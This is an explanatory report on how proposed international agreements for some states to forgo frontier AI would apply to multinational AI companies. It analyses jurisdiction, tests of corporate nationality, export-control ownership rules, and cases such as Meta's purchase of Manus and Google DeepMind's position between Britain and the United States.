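# Multinational AI companies and the question of which state forgoes frontier AI

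## Frontier AI companies and the proposal that some states forgo frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few private companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most of this work. Researchers in AI safety and arms control have proposed international agreements to limit it, and in one version certain states would give up frontier AI while others continued. The parties to such an agreement would be states, but a company developing frontier AI may have its owners in one country, its researchers in another and its computers in a third.

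Google DeepMind, a leading frontier AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. If the British government agreed to forgo frontier AI, would the London laboratory have to stop developing it?

If Britain promised to forgo frontier AI, the effect on Google's researchers in London would depend on the terms of the promise. If Britain promised that nobody would train a frontier model on British soil, they could still design models and train them on Google's computers abroad. A promise that nobody in Britain would work on frontier models would stop them, though Google could then move the work, and probably many of the people, to California. If Britain promised that no British company would build frontier AI, someone would have to decide whether a London laboratory with an American owner is a British company.

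### What frontier AI work requires

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights, and a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. This computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

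Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2 four years earlier. A single top-end chip of that period, working at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have needed more than 600 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips could in principle finish in a little over three weeks, but in practice they would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed and spend much of their time exchanging results. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. That increase would take tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, the output of several large nuclear reactors.

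Compute is the usual word for these specialised chips and the processing power they supply. The chips are kept in data centres, buildings with the electricity and cooling needed to run them. Some AI companies own their data centres, while others rent from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell the use of them over the internet. The customer and the chips may therefore be in different countries. The American firms Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, followed by the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent.

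A frontier AI company needs both skilled researchers and many chips. Its researchers need chips long before the main training run, because they find out which design works by testing many at small scale. The main run then occupies a large share of the company's compute for months. It produces a file of weights, and the company needs chips again to run the model for its customers. A country with excellent researchers but few chips can contribute little besides ideas, and a country with many data centres may have nobody who knows how to use them for a frontier run.

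These ingredients differ in how easily they cross borders. A data centre stays where it is, while researchers can move if they get a visa. Weights are a file, and anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, took account of this in the draft treaty it published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes software as considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and proposes to control AI mainly through the chips, since most of them come from one designer (Nvidia) and one manufacturer (TSMC).

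Belfield's proposal also relies on chips, and it explicitly assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. If developers learned to get the same results from far less compute, or to spread a training run over many small sites, a promise about large training runs would lose much of its value. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting some research as well, which would bring scientists under the agreement even if they never use a large data centre.

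### The nonproliferation bargain

The model for a promise of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire any, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

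In the AI version of the bargain, a restrained state agrees to forgo some part of frontier AI, while the same agreement allows a permitted state to continue. The restrained state gives up a possible source of wealth and military strength, so it will want something in exchange. Chips are the obvious thing to offer. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with an internationally certified system of AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This would require a state to supervise frontier AI but would not require it to forgo it. Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs themselves, which comes closer to a division between permitted and restrained states.

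Belfield's case for borrowing from nuclear controls rests on the small number of companies that supply AI chips. Each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. A handful of governments could therefore withhold the chips from a state that broke its commitment.

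But rewarding a state with advanced chips for forgoing frontier AI would give it the main thing it needs to break the agreement. A country needs these chips to run AI models for its hospitals and businesses on any large scale, and enough of them can also train a frontier model, so somebody would have to monitor their use. The permitted states could instead offer access to finished models over the internet. That is safer for them, but it leaves the restrained state dependent on companies that a foreign government can order to cut it off.

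The nuclear comparison is weaker still because companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes of the 1960s. A government that renounced the bomb was mostly making a promise about its own conduct. Even if frontier governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, as Belfield thinks, a restrained state would be making a promise about companies it does not own, some of them headquartered in a permitted state.

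### US-China talks as of December 2026

Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced so far obliges either country to forgo frontier AI or to seek such a promise from anyone else. Their agreements on AI mostly concern communication, and the only limit on the use of AI that the American side has reported applies to military decisions.

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the restart to Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed to open a new dialogue. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and added a channel for each side to alert the other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026),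 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. Exchanging testing methods assumes that both countries will keep building such models.

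Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke sarcastically pointed out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which Xinhua did not mention. This limits one use of the technology, and a country could fully comply while training the largest models in the world.

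Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. So the United States is already trying to hold back China's frontier AI, without China's agreement and without offering anything in return. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

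### Jurisdiction, control and responsibility

Under MIRI's draft, each signatory would have to prevent large training runs "within its jurisdiction". The effect of any such agreement depends largely on phrases like this, which need some explanation.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules over a place, a person or an activity. A state needs a ground for claiming it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of data centres outside the United States, takes its account of these grounds from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a standard American reference work.

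The most familiar ground for jurisdiction is territory. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, so Britain can set safety rules for a data centre in Wales whoever owns it. A state may also have jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. When foreign manufacturers meet abroad and fix the price of goods they sell in the United States, American prosecutors can charge them, because American buyers pay the higher price. Richardson and colleagues treat effects as part of the territorial ground, while many lawyers list them separately.

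A state may also make rules for its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. American law, for instance, can require an American cloud provider to hand over data it stores on a server in Ireland. China has comparable laws for Chinese companies.

A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad to protect its own security and basic functions. For example, it may prosecute a foreigner who forges its passports in another country, even if none of its citizens took part and the forgeries never crossed its border. States invoke this ground sparingly. It could apply broadly to AI, since a government that saw a foreign training run as a security threat might claim authority over a laboratory with which it had no other connection. The laboratory's own government would almost certainly object.

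Several states can thus have a valid claim to jurisdiction over the same activity, and even a valid claim may have no effect. Richardson and colleagues stress that a government which claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control over it. Whether it can restrict the use of the chips depends on its power to enforce, how far the company cooperates and agreements with the other governments involved. A state may make rules for its companies abroad, but it may not send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent.

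The word "control" has two easily confused meanings here. In arms-control treaties, it means a state's actual power over a place, whether or not the state has legal title to it. The United States controls the land under its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, although Cuba retains sovereignty over it. Corporate control means the power to decide what a company does, through shares, votes or contracts. Alphabet has corporate control of Google DeepMind. The British government does not, but it has jurisdiction over the company's London offices and can close them as a last resort.

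Responsibility concerns who answers for a breach. A restrained state might ban frontier training, only for a company under its jurisdiction to secretly break the law. Whether the state has also broken its promise depends on the wording of the agreement, and on whether international law treats the company's act, or the state's failure to prevent it, as a wrong by the state.

### An example company

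Real companies have complicated histories, so an invented one helps to distinguish these claims. Its ultimate parent (the firm at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters in State A, which is the home state. The company also has a laboratory in State B and a data centre in State C, which are host states, and employs researchers who are citizens of State D.

| State | Its link to the company | Main ground of jurisdiction | What it could order |
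|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ultimate parent | Nationality of the parent | The parent to stop frontier work throughout the group |
| B | Laboratory | Territory | The laboratory to close or change its work |
| C | Data centre | Territory | The data centre to refuse or halt a training run |
| D | Researchers | Nationality of the researchers | Its citizens not to work on frontier models |

Suppose only State B, of the four states, has promised to forgo frontier AI. If B closes the laboratory, it keeps its promise on any reading, but the parent company can reopen the project in A within months. If B forbids only training runs on its own soil, the laboratory's staff can stay in B and train a frontier model over the internet on chips in C without breaking B's law.

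If State A is instead the restrained state and State B a permitted one, A can order the parent to stop work everywhere, including in the laboratory. B may object, since the laboratory employs people in B and B has not forgone frontier AI. It could pass a law forbidding the laboratory to obey such foreign orders, and the laboratory's managers would then have to break the law of one state or the other.

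State D is in the weakest position to enforce a restriction. It can make it a crime for its citizens to train frontier models anywhere in the world, but it cannot arrest those living in B, and B has no obvious reason to send them home. If D were the restrained state, all its laws could be consistent with its promise and its citizens could still build the next frontier model in B.

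## What a state can give up: owning, hosting, building, knowing and using

A promise to forgo frontier AI could cover at least five things: owning frontier companies, hosting their data centres, building the models, knowing how to build them, and using them. A state can make any one of these promises without the others, and the same promise may require some states to give up far more than others, or nothing at all.

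A state gives up owning if it bars frontier work by any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Britain could promise this without restricting Google DeepMind, because its parent is American.

A state that gives up hosting allows on its soil no data centre large enough to train a frontier model. Its companies could still rent chips abroad.

Giving up building means either that the state's companies train no frontier models, or that nobody trains one on its soil. A British company might train a model in Norway and an American company might train one in Wales, so an agreement would have to specify which of these it forbids, or whether it forbids both. Either way, data centres in Britain could keep running finished models for customers.

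Knowing means having the expertise to design and train frontier models. A state gives it up by closing the laboratories and forbidding the research, and perhaps by no longer teaching the subject. Its researchers would keep their knowledge, but they would fall behind, and nobody would replace them. This would change little for a country that hosted data centres for foreign companies and had few researchers of its own.

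If a state gives up using frontier AI, nobody in the country may run a frontier model or reach one over the internet. Most countries have no frontier company and train no frontier models, but people in nearly all of them use the models, so most governments would lose more by this promise than by any of the others.

The table applies the five promises to the example company, with its parent in State A, its laboratory in State B and its data centre in State C. Each column shows what stops if only that state has made the promise.

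| Promise | A alone | B alone | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | The parent's frontier business, unless it sells the business or moves its headquarters | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hosting | Nothing | Nothing | The data centre's frontier work |
| Building | All the company's training runs, wherever the chips are | Nothing, unless the laboratory counts as a company of B | Training in C, though the company can train elsewhere |
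| Knowing | Nothing, since the researchers work in B | The laboratory's research, though the staff can move | Nothing |
| Using | Sales in A | Sales in B, and the laboratory's tests of its own models | Sales in C, and perhaps running models there for customers abroad |

If other governments offered State B advanced chips for giving up owning, hosting and building, they would get nothing in return, because its laboratory could carry on as before with the chips in C. State A's promise about building has the widest effect on the company, but a new company from another country could hire the laboratory's staff and continue their work.

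### What the main proposals restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. Every member would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The limit on further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

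To make these limits enforceable, each state would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist with a few chips would therefore be exempt, and anyone trying to break the main ban with a cluster just under the limit would need a long time to do it.

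The draft restricts building and knowing. It would ban or monitor research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Members also could not fund, host or teach the banned research, a rule Scher and colleagues added for companies that work across several jurisdictions. If the example company's laboratory in B did banned research, A would be in breach for letting the parent company pay for it. Companies could keep their data centres, which would be monitored, and everyone could keep using existing models.

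Under this draft, no state would be free to continue frontier AI development, but the United States and China could each veto everyone else's medium-sized training runs. Another version of the article on training, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the same thresholds but leaves approval to an international agency, and approval is automatic if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. A restrained state would probably prefer this version.

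Scher and colleagues could leave the use of models unrestricted partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of speeding up AI research much by themselves. That is no longer a safe assumption, since models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. A state that gives up its researchers but keeps access to the best models may keep some of its ability to do AI research.

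Miotti and Wasil's 2023 proposal for a global compute cap goes further. Its upper limit is also 10²⁴ FLOP, but states would have to prohibit possessing and using models above that limit, as well as developing them, for both civilian and military purposes. Taken literally, this would outlaw GPT-4. Models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would remain legal under regulation, and the members would review the upper limit every year.

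Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would set conditions on the countries that host chips. It is modelled on the NPT article that forbids members to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Chip exporters would likewise refuse to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies by not regulating them. The scheme would need the active support of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling chips would not help a haven for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. But a company from an uncertified country could still rent chips in a certified one, where it would only have to follow local regulations.

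*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a rule for companies spread over several states. It proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or projects. Participating states would refuse to import AI products if any jurisdiction in the supply chain lacked a certificate. The example company could therefore export to those states only if A, B and C were all certified.

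Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, the American aviation regulator can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Like Belfield's agreement, their scheme would make states regulate frontier AI rather than forgo it, though a certificate could in principle require a state to have no frontier training at all.

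In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries would continue slowly. This plan would not divide countries into permitted and restrained states either.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their money, chips and researchers to build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that countries that cannot build their own models must either depend on foreign ones or avoid them and be weaker. A state that gave up building models but kept using them, which is roughly what a nonproliferation bargain would offer,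 would be choosing dependency.

The blueprint also treats hosting and owning as separate problems. The partnership should minimise its use of chips located outside the member states and of chips that foreign companies own, so an American company's data centre in France would not solve the ownership problem.

### States that "could house" frontier development

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training like MIRI's and asks when the signatories should relax it. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and thinks every other state that "could house" frontier development would probably sign too, but allows that some less capable states may not.

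The word "house" refers to territory, so it leaves out a country whose companies train models elsewhere or whose citizens work in foreign laboratories. The paper treats companies mainly as interested parties that would try to get the restrictions lifted. Finke does not discuss a company with offices in a member state and chips in a holdout.

This affects Finke's recommendation that withdrawal require four months' notice. Finke reasons that a holdout might acquire the chips for a frontier run and start building a data centre, and that the fastest such project so far took about four months. If the example company already had its data centre in a holdout, nobody would need to build one, and the notice period could be longer than the time the members had.

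### Who should be compensated

In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, described the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear power as a sort of compensation. It was obvious who should receive it, because the countries concerned had given up their own actual or possible weapons programmes. It is less obvious who should be compensated when a state gives up a company that belongs to someone else. A reasonable starting point is to compensate the state that bears the loss.

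Suppose Britain agrees to end frontier work at Google DeepMind in London while the United States remains a permitted state. Alphabet owns the laboratory. Britain has no claim to its profits beyond tax, does not hold the model weights and cannot decide what the researchers build. On this view, Britain has given up an American asset, and any compensation should go to Alphabet or to the United States.

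But Alphabet would keep most of what it had, because it could move the work to California. It would lose some months and the staff who refused to move. The United States might even gain, because many of the researchers would end up there and pay American taxes. It would be strange for a permitted state to claim compensation for this, especially since it would probably be one of the states paying it.

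Britain would lose the jobs, the income tax on some very high salaries, and people who might otherwise have taught students or founded British companies. None of these losses depends on who owns the laboratory. Expertise is also one of the main things a country like Britain can offer. In Belfield's list of what American allies could bring to a joint frontier project, Britain and Canada contribute AI talent.

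Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates how much talent these countries have, because it includes people born there who now work in California. Their departure illustrates how easily a country can lose its experts, and Britain could not expect all of its own to return when the agreement ended.

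So a host state has a good claim to compensation, though a different one from the owner's. Access to American models would be poor compensation for Britain, which could probably buy that access anyway. Money to keep the researchers employed in Britain on permitted work, such as AI for medicine, would match the loss better. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent. But Britain would then still have many people able to build frontier models, and the other parties would want to monitor them closely.

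Paying the host is also practical, because it can refuse to cooperate. The American government could order Alphabet to stop frontier work everywhere, including London, but a permitted state has little reason to do so. If the other parties want the London laboratory closed and Alphabet does not, they need the British government to act.

Private owners may have a separate claim to compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could acquire privately owned chips under its constitutional power to take property for public purposes, provided it pays for them. If State C took over or shut the example company's data centre, C might owe the owner in State A money under its own law or an investment treaty. C would also lose the tax revenue. A host state would be unwise to sign an agreement without knowing who would cover these costs.

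Some governments may care more about safety than about money. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, argues that because middle powers have little or no control over how superpowers handle the risk of human extinction from AI, most of them have an interest in stopping anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. A government that accepted this argument would want limits on the permitted states in return for forgoing frontier AI, and no quantity of chips would substitute for those limits.

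## Which state a company belongs to

A state that promises to give up owning frontier companies, or to stop its companies from building frontier models, needs a way to determine which companies are its own. Lawyers use several tests of corporate nationality, and the four main ones can assign the same company to four different countries.

Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state under whose law its founders registered it. Anyone can check this in a public register, but it is the easiest fact to arrange, since a company can register in the Cayman Islands without employing anyone there.

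Under the seat-of-management test, a company belongs to the state where its directors and senior managers run the business. That place is harder to fake, but a company whose directors live in three countries and meet by video may have no obvious seat.

An ownership test assigns a company to the country of its majority shareholders. They usually profit most from the company and can decide what it does. But shares change hands, and the test needs a rule for counting them when one company owns part of another.

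The headquarters test assigns a company to the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The US chip rule of November 2026 uses a version of this test, under which Google DeepMind is American.

All four tests assign a bakery in Lyon to the same state, but they often give different answers for multinational companies, which can also restructure to suit whichever test applies.

### Barcelona Traction

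The best-known ruling on corporate nationality comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. It concerned Barcelona Traction, a power company with its registered office in Toronto and subsidiaries that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and a Spanish group bought the subsidiaries at auction. Belgium sued Spain because Belgians owned 88 percent of Barcelona Traction's shares. It relied on diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim for a national whom another state has wronged.

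The ICJ (1970) rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one. It held that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada. Canada had pressed Spain for some years and then given up, but the court found that this did not transfer the right to Belgium.

Part of the reasoning came from company law, which treats a company as a legal person separate from its shareholders. A wrong done to the company may therefore cost shareholders money without infringing any of their rights.

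The judges also worried about the consequences of letting Belgium sue. If 88 percent of the shares gave a country a claim, it was hard to see why 1 percent should not. Shares in international companies are scattered and often change hands, so Spain might have settled with Canada and then faced new claims from several other governments. People who set up a company abroad usually do it for tax or other advantages, and the judges thought it fair that they should also bear the risk of depending on that country's protection.

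The judges in the Barcelona Traction case did not hold that registration is always enough to establish which state a company belongs to. They noted that some states protect a company only if it is managed in their territory or their nationals own much of it. Barcelona Traction in any case had real ties to Canada, where it had kept its office, accounts and share register for over fifty years.

The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts rules of international law, later proposed an exception for companies with hardly any connection to the state where they registered. A company would belong to another state if foreigners controlled it, it did no substantial business where it registered, and its management and financial control were both in that other state. Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argued against this exception in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*.

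The ICJ was deciding which state may claim for a wrong, whereas an arms-control agreement has to settle which state must prevent one. It is usually an advantage for two states to have a duty to stop the same training run, although it is a problem for two states to claim compensation for the same loss. The judges counted the founders' freedom to choose where to register in favour of their rule, but that freedom would defeat a ban, because the founders would choose a country that had not signed.

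Another passage of the judgment is more useful for arms control. The judges noted that national courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", looking past the company to the people behind it, for instance to stop someone from evading a legal obligation. During both world wars, governments did this to enemy-controlled companies, including some that had the government's own nationality.

### Rules that follow ownership

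Restrictions on who can obtain a technology have often relied on ownership tests. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with certain American goods, software or technology without a government licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless they were listed too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary abroad and keep buying through it until the government listed that subsidiary.

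The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies.

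In one of BIS's examples, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of an unlisted one. Together they own 50 percent, so the unlisted company falls under the rule. BIS tests each link in the ownership chain separately, so if the unlisted company owns half of a subsidiary, the subsidiary also falls under the rule, even though the two listed companies' combined indirect share of it is only 25 percent.

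The exporter has to find out who owns its customer, and BIS can punish even an honest mistake. An exporter who cannot establish what percentage of the customer is owned by listed companies must normally apply for a licence. BIS also warns exporters to look more closely at customers that share directors with a listed company or have one as a large minority shareholder. The rule does not apply to a company if none of its Chinese owners are on the list.

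The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes the suspension as part of a US-China trade deal. Days before the year ended, BIS issued its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, Treasury Secretary Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing. Washington thus treated its ownership test as something to trade. The parties to an AI agreement would need to write the test into the treaty so that no government could suspend it alone.

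Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, uses an ownership test to decide which companies it will serve. It already refused to serve China and some other countries, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars any company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies would find this hard to resist even abroad. It also feared that Chinese companies would use Claude to improve their own models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

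The two thresholds differ by a single share. If a listed Chinese company and a British one each own half of a joint venture, the venture meets the Affiliates Rule's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic might still bar it, because its policy also covers other ownership structures that give control to someone in an unsupported country.

### One company under each test

Suppose a company called Labco trains frontier models. It is registered in the Cayman Islands, and its directors and senior managers work in Singapore. Holdco, a British company, owns 60 percent of Labco, and American investment funds own the other 40 percent. Topco, which has its headquarters in Beijing, owns 55 percent of Holdco, and British investors own the other 45 percent. No one owns a majority of Topco.

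| Test | Labco's state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Cayman Islands | Labco registered there |
| Seat of management | Singapore | Its directors and senior managers work there |
| Direct majority owner | Britain | Holdco owns 60 percent |
| Largest share after multiplying through the chain | United States | American funds have 40 percent, Topco 33 percent and British investors 27 percent |
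| Majority at each link | China | Topco has a majority of Holdco, which has a majority of Labco |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | China | Topco is at the top of the chain |

If Topco were on the Entity List, Labco would fall under the Affiliates Rule. Whether Labco would cross Anthropic's 50 percent line depends on how Anthropic counts indirect ownership, and it did not specify a method in its announcement. Topco has a majority at each link in the chain, but multiplying the stakes gives it 33 percent of Labco (55 percent of 60 percent).

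Other laws set the line much lower. The 2024 American law aimed at TikTok counts a company as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold at least 20 percent of it. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, now has 19.9 percent of the American business, according to Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*.

A small sale can change Labco's nationality. If Topco sold 6 percent of Holdco to British investors, its stake would fall to 49 percent, Holdco would become the ultimate parent, and the last two rows of the table would change from China to Britain. The sale would transfer an indirect stake of less than 4 percent in Labco. Topco could probably still win the vote at most of Holdco's shareholder meetings if the other owners were small and divided.

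An agreement could hold responsible every state that any of the tests identifies, much as the rules on seabed mining require more than one state to sponsor certain companies. This works if all of those states are restrained. If Britain were restrained but China were not, Britain would have to stop work that China could allow, so the agreement would also need to settle which state's position prevails.

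### Meta's purchase of Manus

A company can also change its nationality by moving. Manus, a company with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore. It makes AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks such as research with little human help. Chambers traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, set up in 2022, whose engineers reportedly developed an early version of Manus. A Singapore company with a similar name followed in about 2023.

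In spring 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reported that these changes allowed it to get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

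On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which had reportedly paid more than $2 billion. Earlier that month Manus had said it had 105 employees, in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The ICJ's rule would have made Manus Singaporean, and so would the International Law Commission's exception, since Manus did substantial business in Singapore.

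China nevertheless prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. Beijing announced the decision in one line, quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), and gave no reasons. Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security review rules that took effect in 2021.

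In Chambers' reconstruction of the legal argument, Chinese regulators could treat Manus's early work in Beijing, its move to Singapore and its sale to Meta as one continuous matter. China's foreign investment law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the regulators prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" without naming a company. Registering abroad does not exempt a company from such a test, but no company can tell in advance how much Chinese history is enough to trigger it.

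O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) noted that the deal had closed four months before the order and that Meta had already integrated Manus into its operations. The parties still undid it. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that the Chinese technology company Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back.

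Manus is independent again. On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital, Tencent and others. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars, adds that the firm was reportedly considering a joint venture registered in China as a step towards a Hong Kong stock listing.

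Meta's reasons for complying may have had little to do with corporate nationality. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) notes that Beijing had reportedly restricted two of Manus's founders from leaving China. The original press report described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and China's commerce ministry said it was not aware of it. Meta also sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies and probably did not want to lose their business.

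### Moving to escape a ban

A state that forbids its own companies to build frontier models gives them a reason to change nationality. A company that wants to continue can register abroad, move its managers and sell a majority of its shares to foreigners, until no test of nationality connects it to that state. Its weights and many of its researchers could follow. A state outside the agreement would probably be happy to help, since it would gain a frontier laboratory. The restrained state would lose the company, and the other parties to the agreement would gain nothing because the work would continue.

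A state can make it difficult for a company to leave. It can block a sale to foreign buyers, as China did with Manus, or require a licence to send weights, code or technical knowledge abroad. China already restricts the export of certain technologies, though Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology is among them. China has also tightened its oversight of investment abroad since 1 July 2026, according to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng 2026). A state can also stop the founders from leaving the country, although courts in Britain or the United States would probably not allow this for people accused of no crime.

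The Manus case supports this reply only in part. China undid the sale after Manus had moved, and the order did not require the company to return. Its annualised revenue reportedly rose from $100 million at the time of the purchase to about $500 million by June, while Meta was unwinding the deal. If Manus had been a frontier laboratory and China a restrained state, China would have changed who owned the laboratory without stopping its work.

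Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that China's decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. But a government that had promised to forgo frontier AI would have reason to act earlier, and could require permission before a frontier company moved its headquarters, weights or main research team. If Belfield is right that only five to ten companies matter, officials could watch all of them.

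The agreement could also fix each company's nationality as of a date before the negotiations began, so that moving later would not release it from the ban. Researchers could still resign and start a new company abroad. To prevent this, the parties would have to follow the people and the technology, as China seems to have done with Manus, and they would face the same difficulty in deciding how much continuity is enough to bring the new company under the ban. They would also need the new company's host country to cooperate.

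## Google DeepMind between Britain and the United States

Google DeepMind resembles the example company more closely than Manus did. Its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is based in California, its best-known laboratory is in London, and it trains its models on computers that belong to other parts of Google.

### From London start-up to Google division

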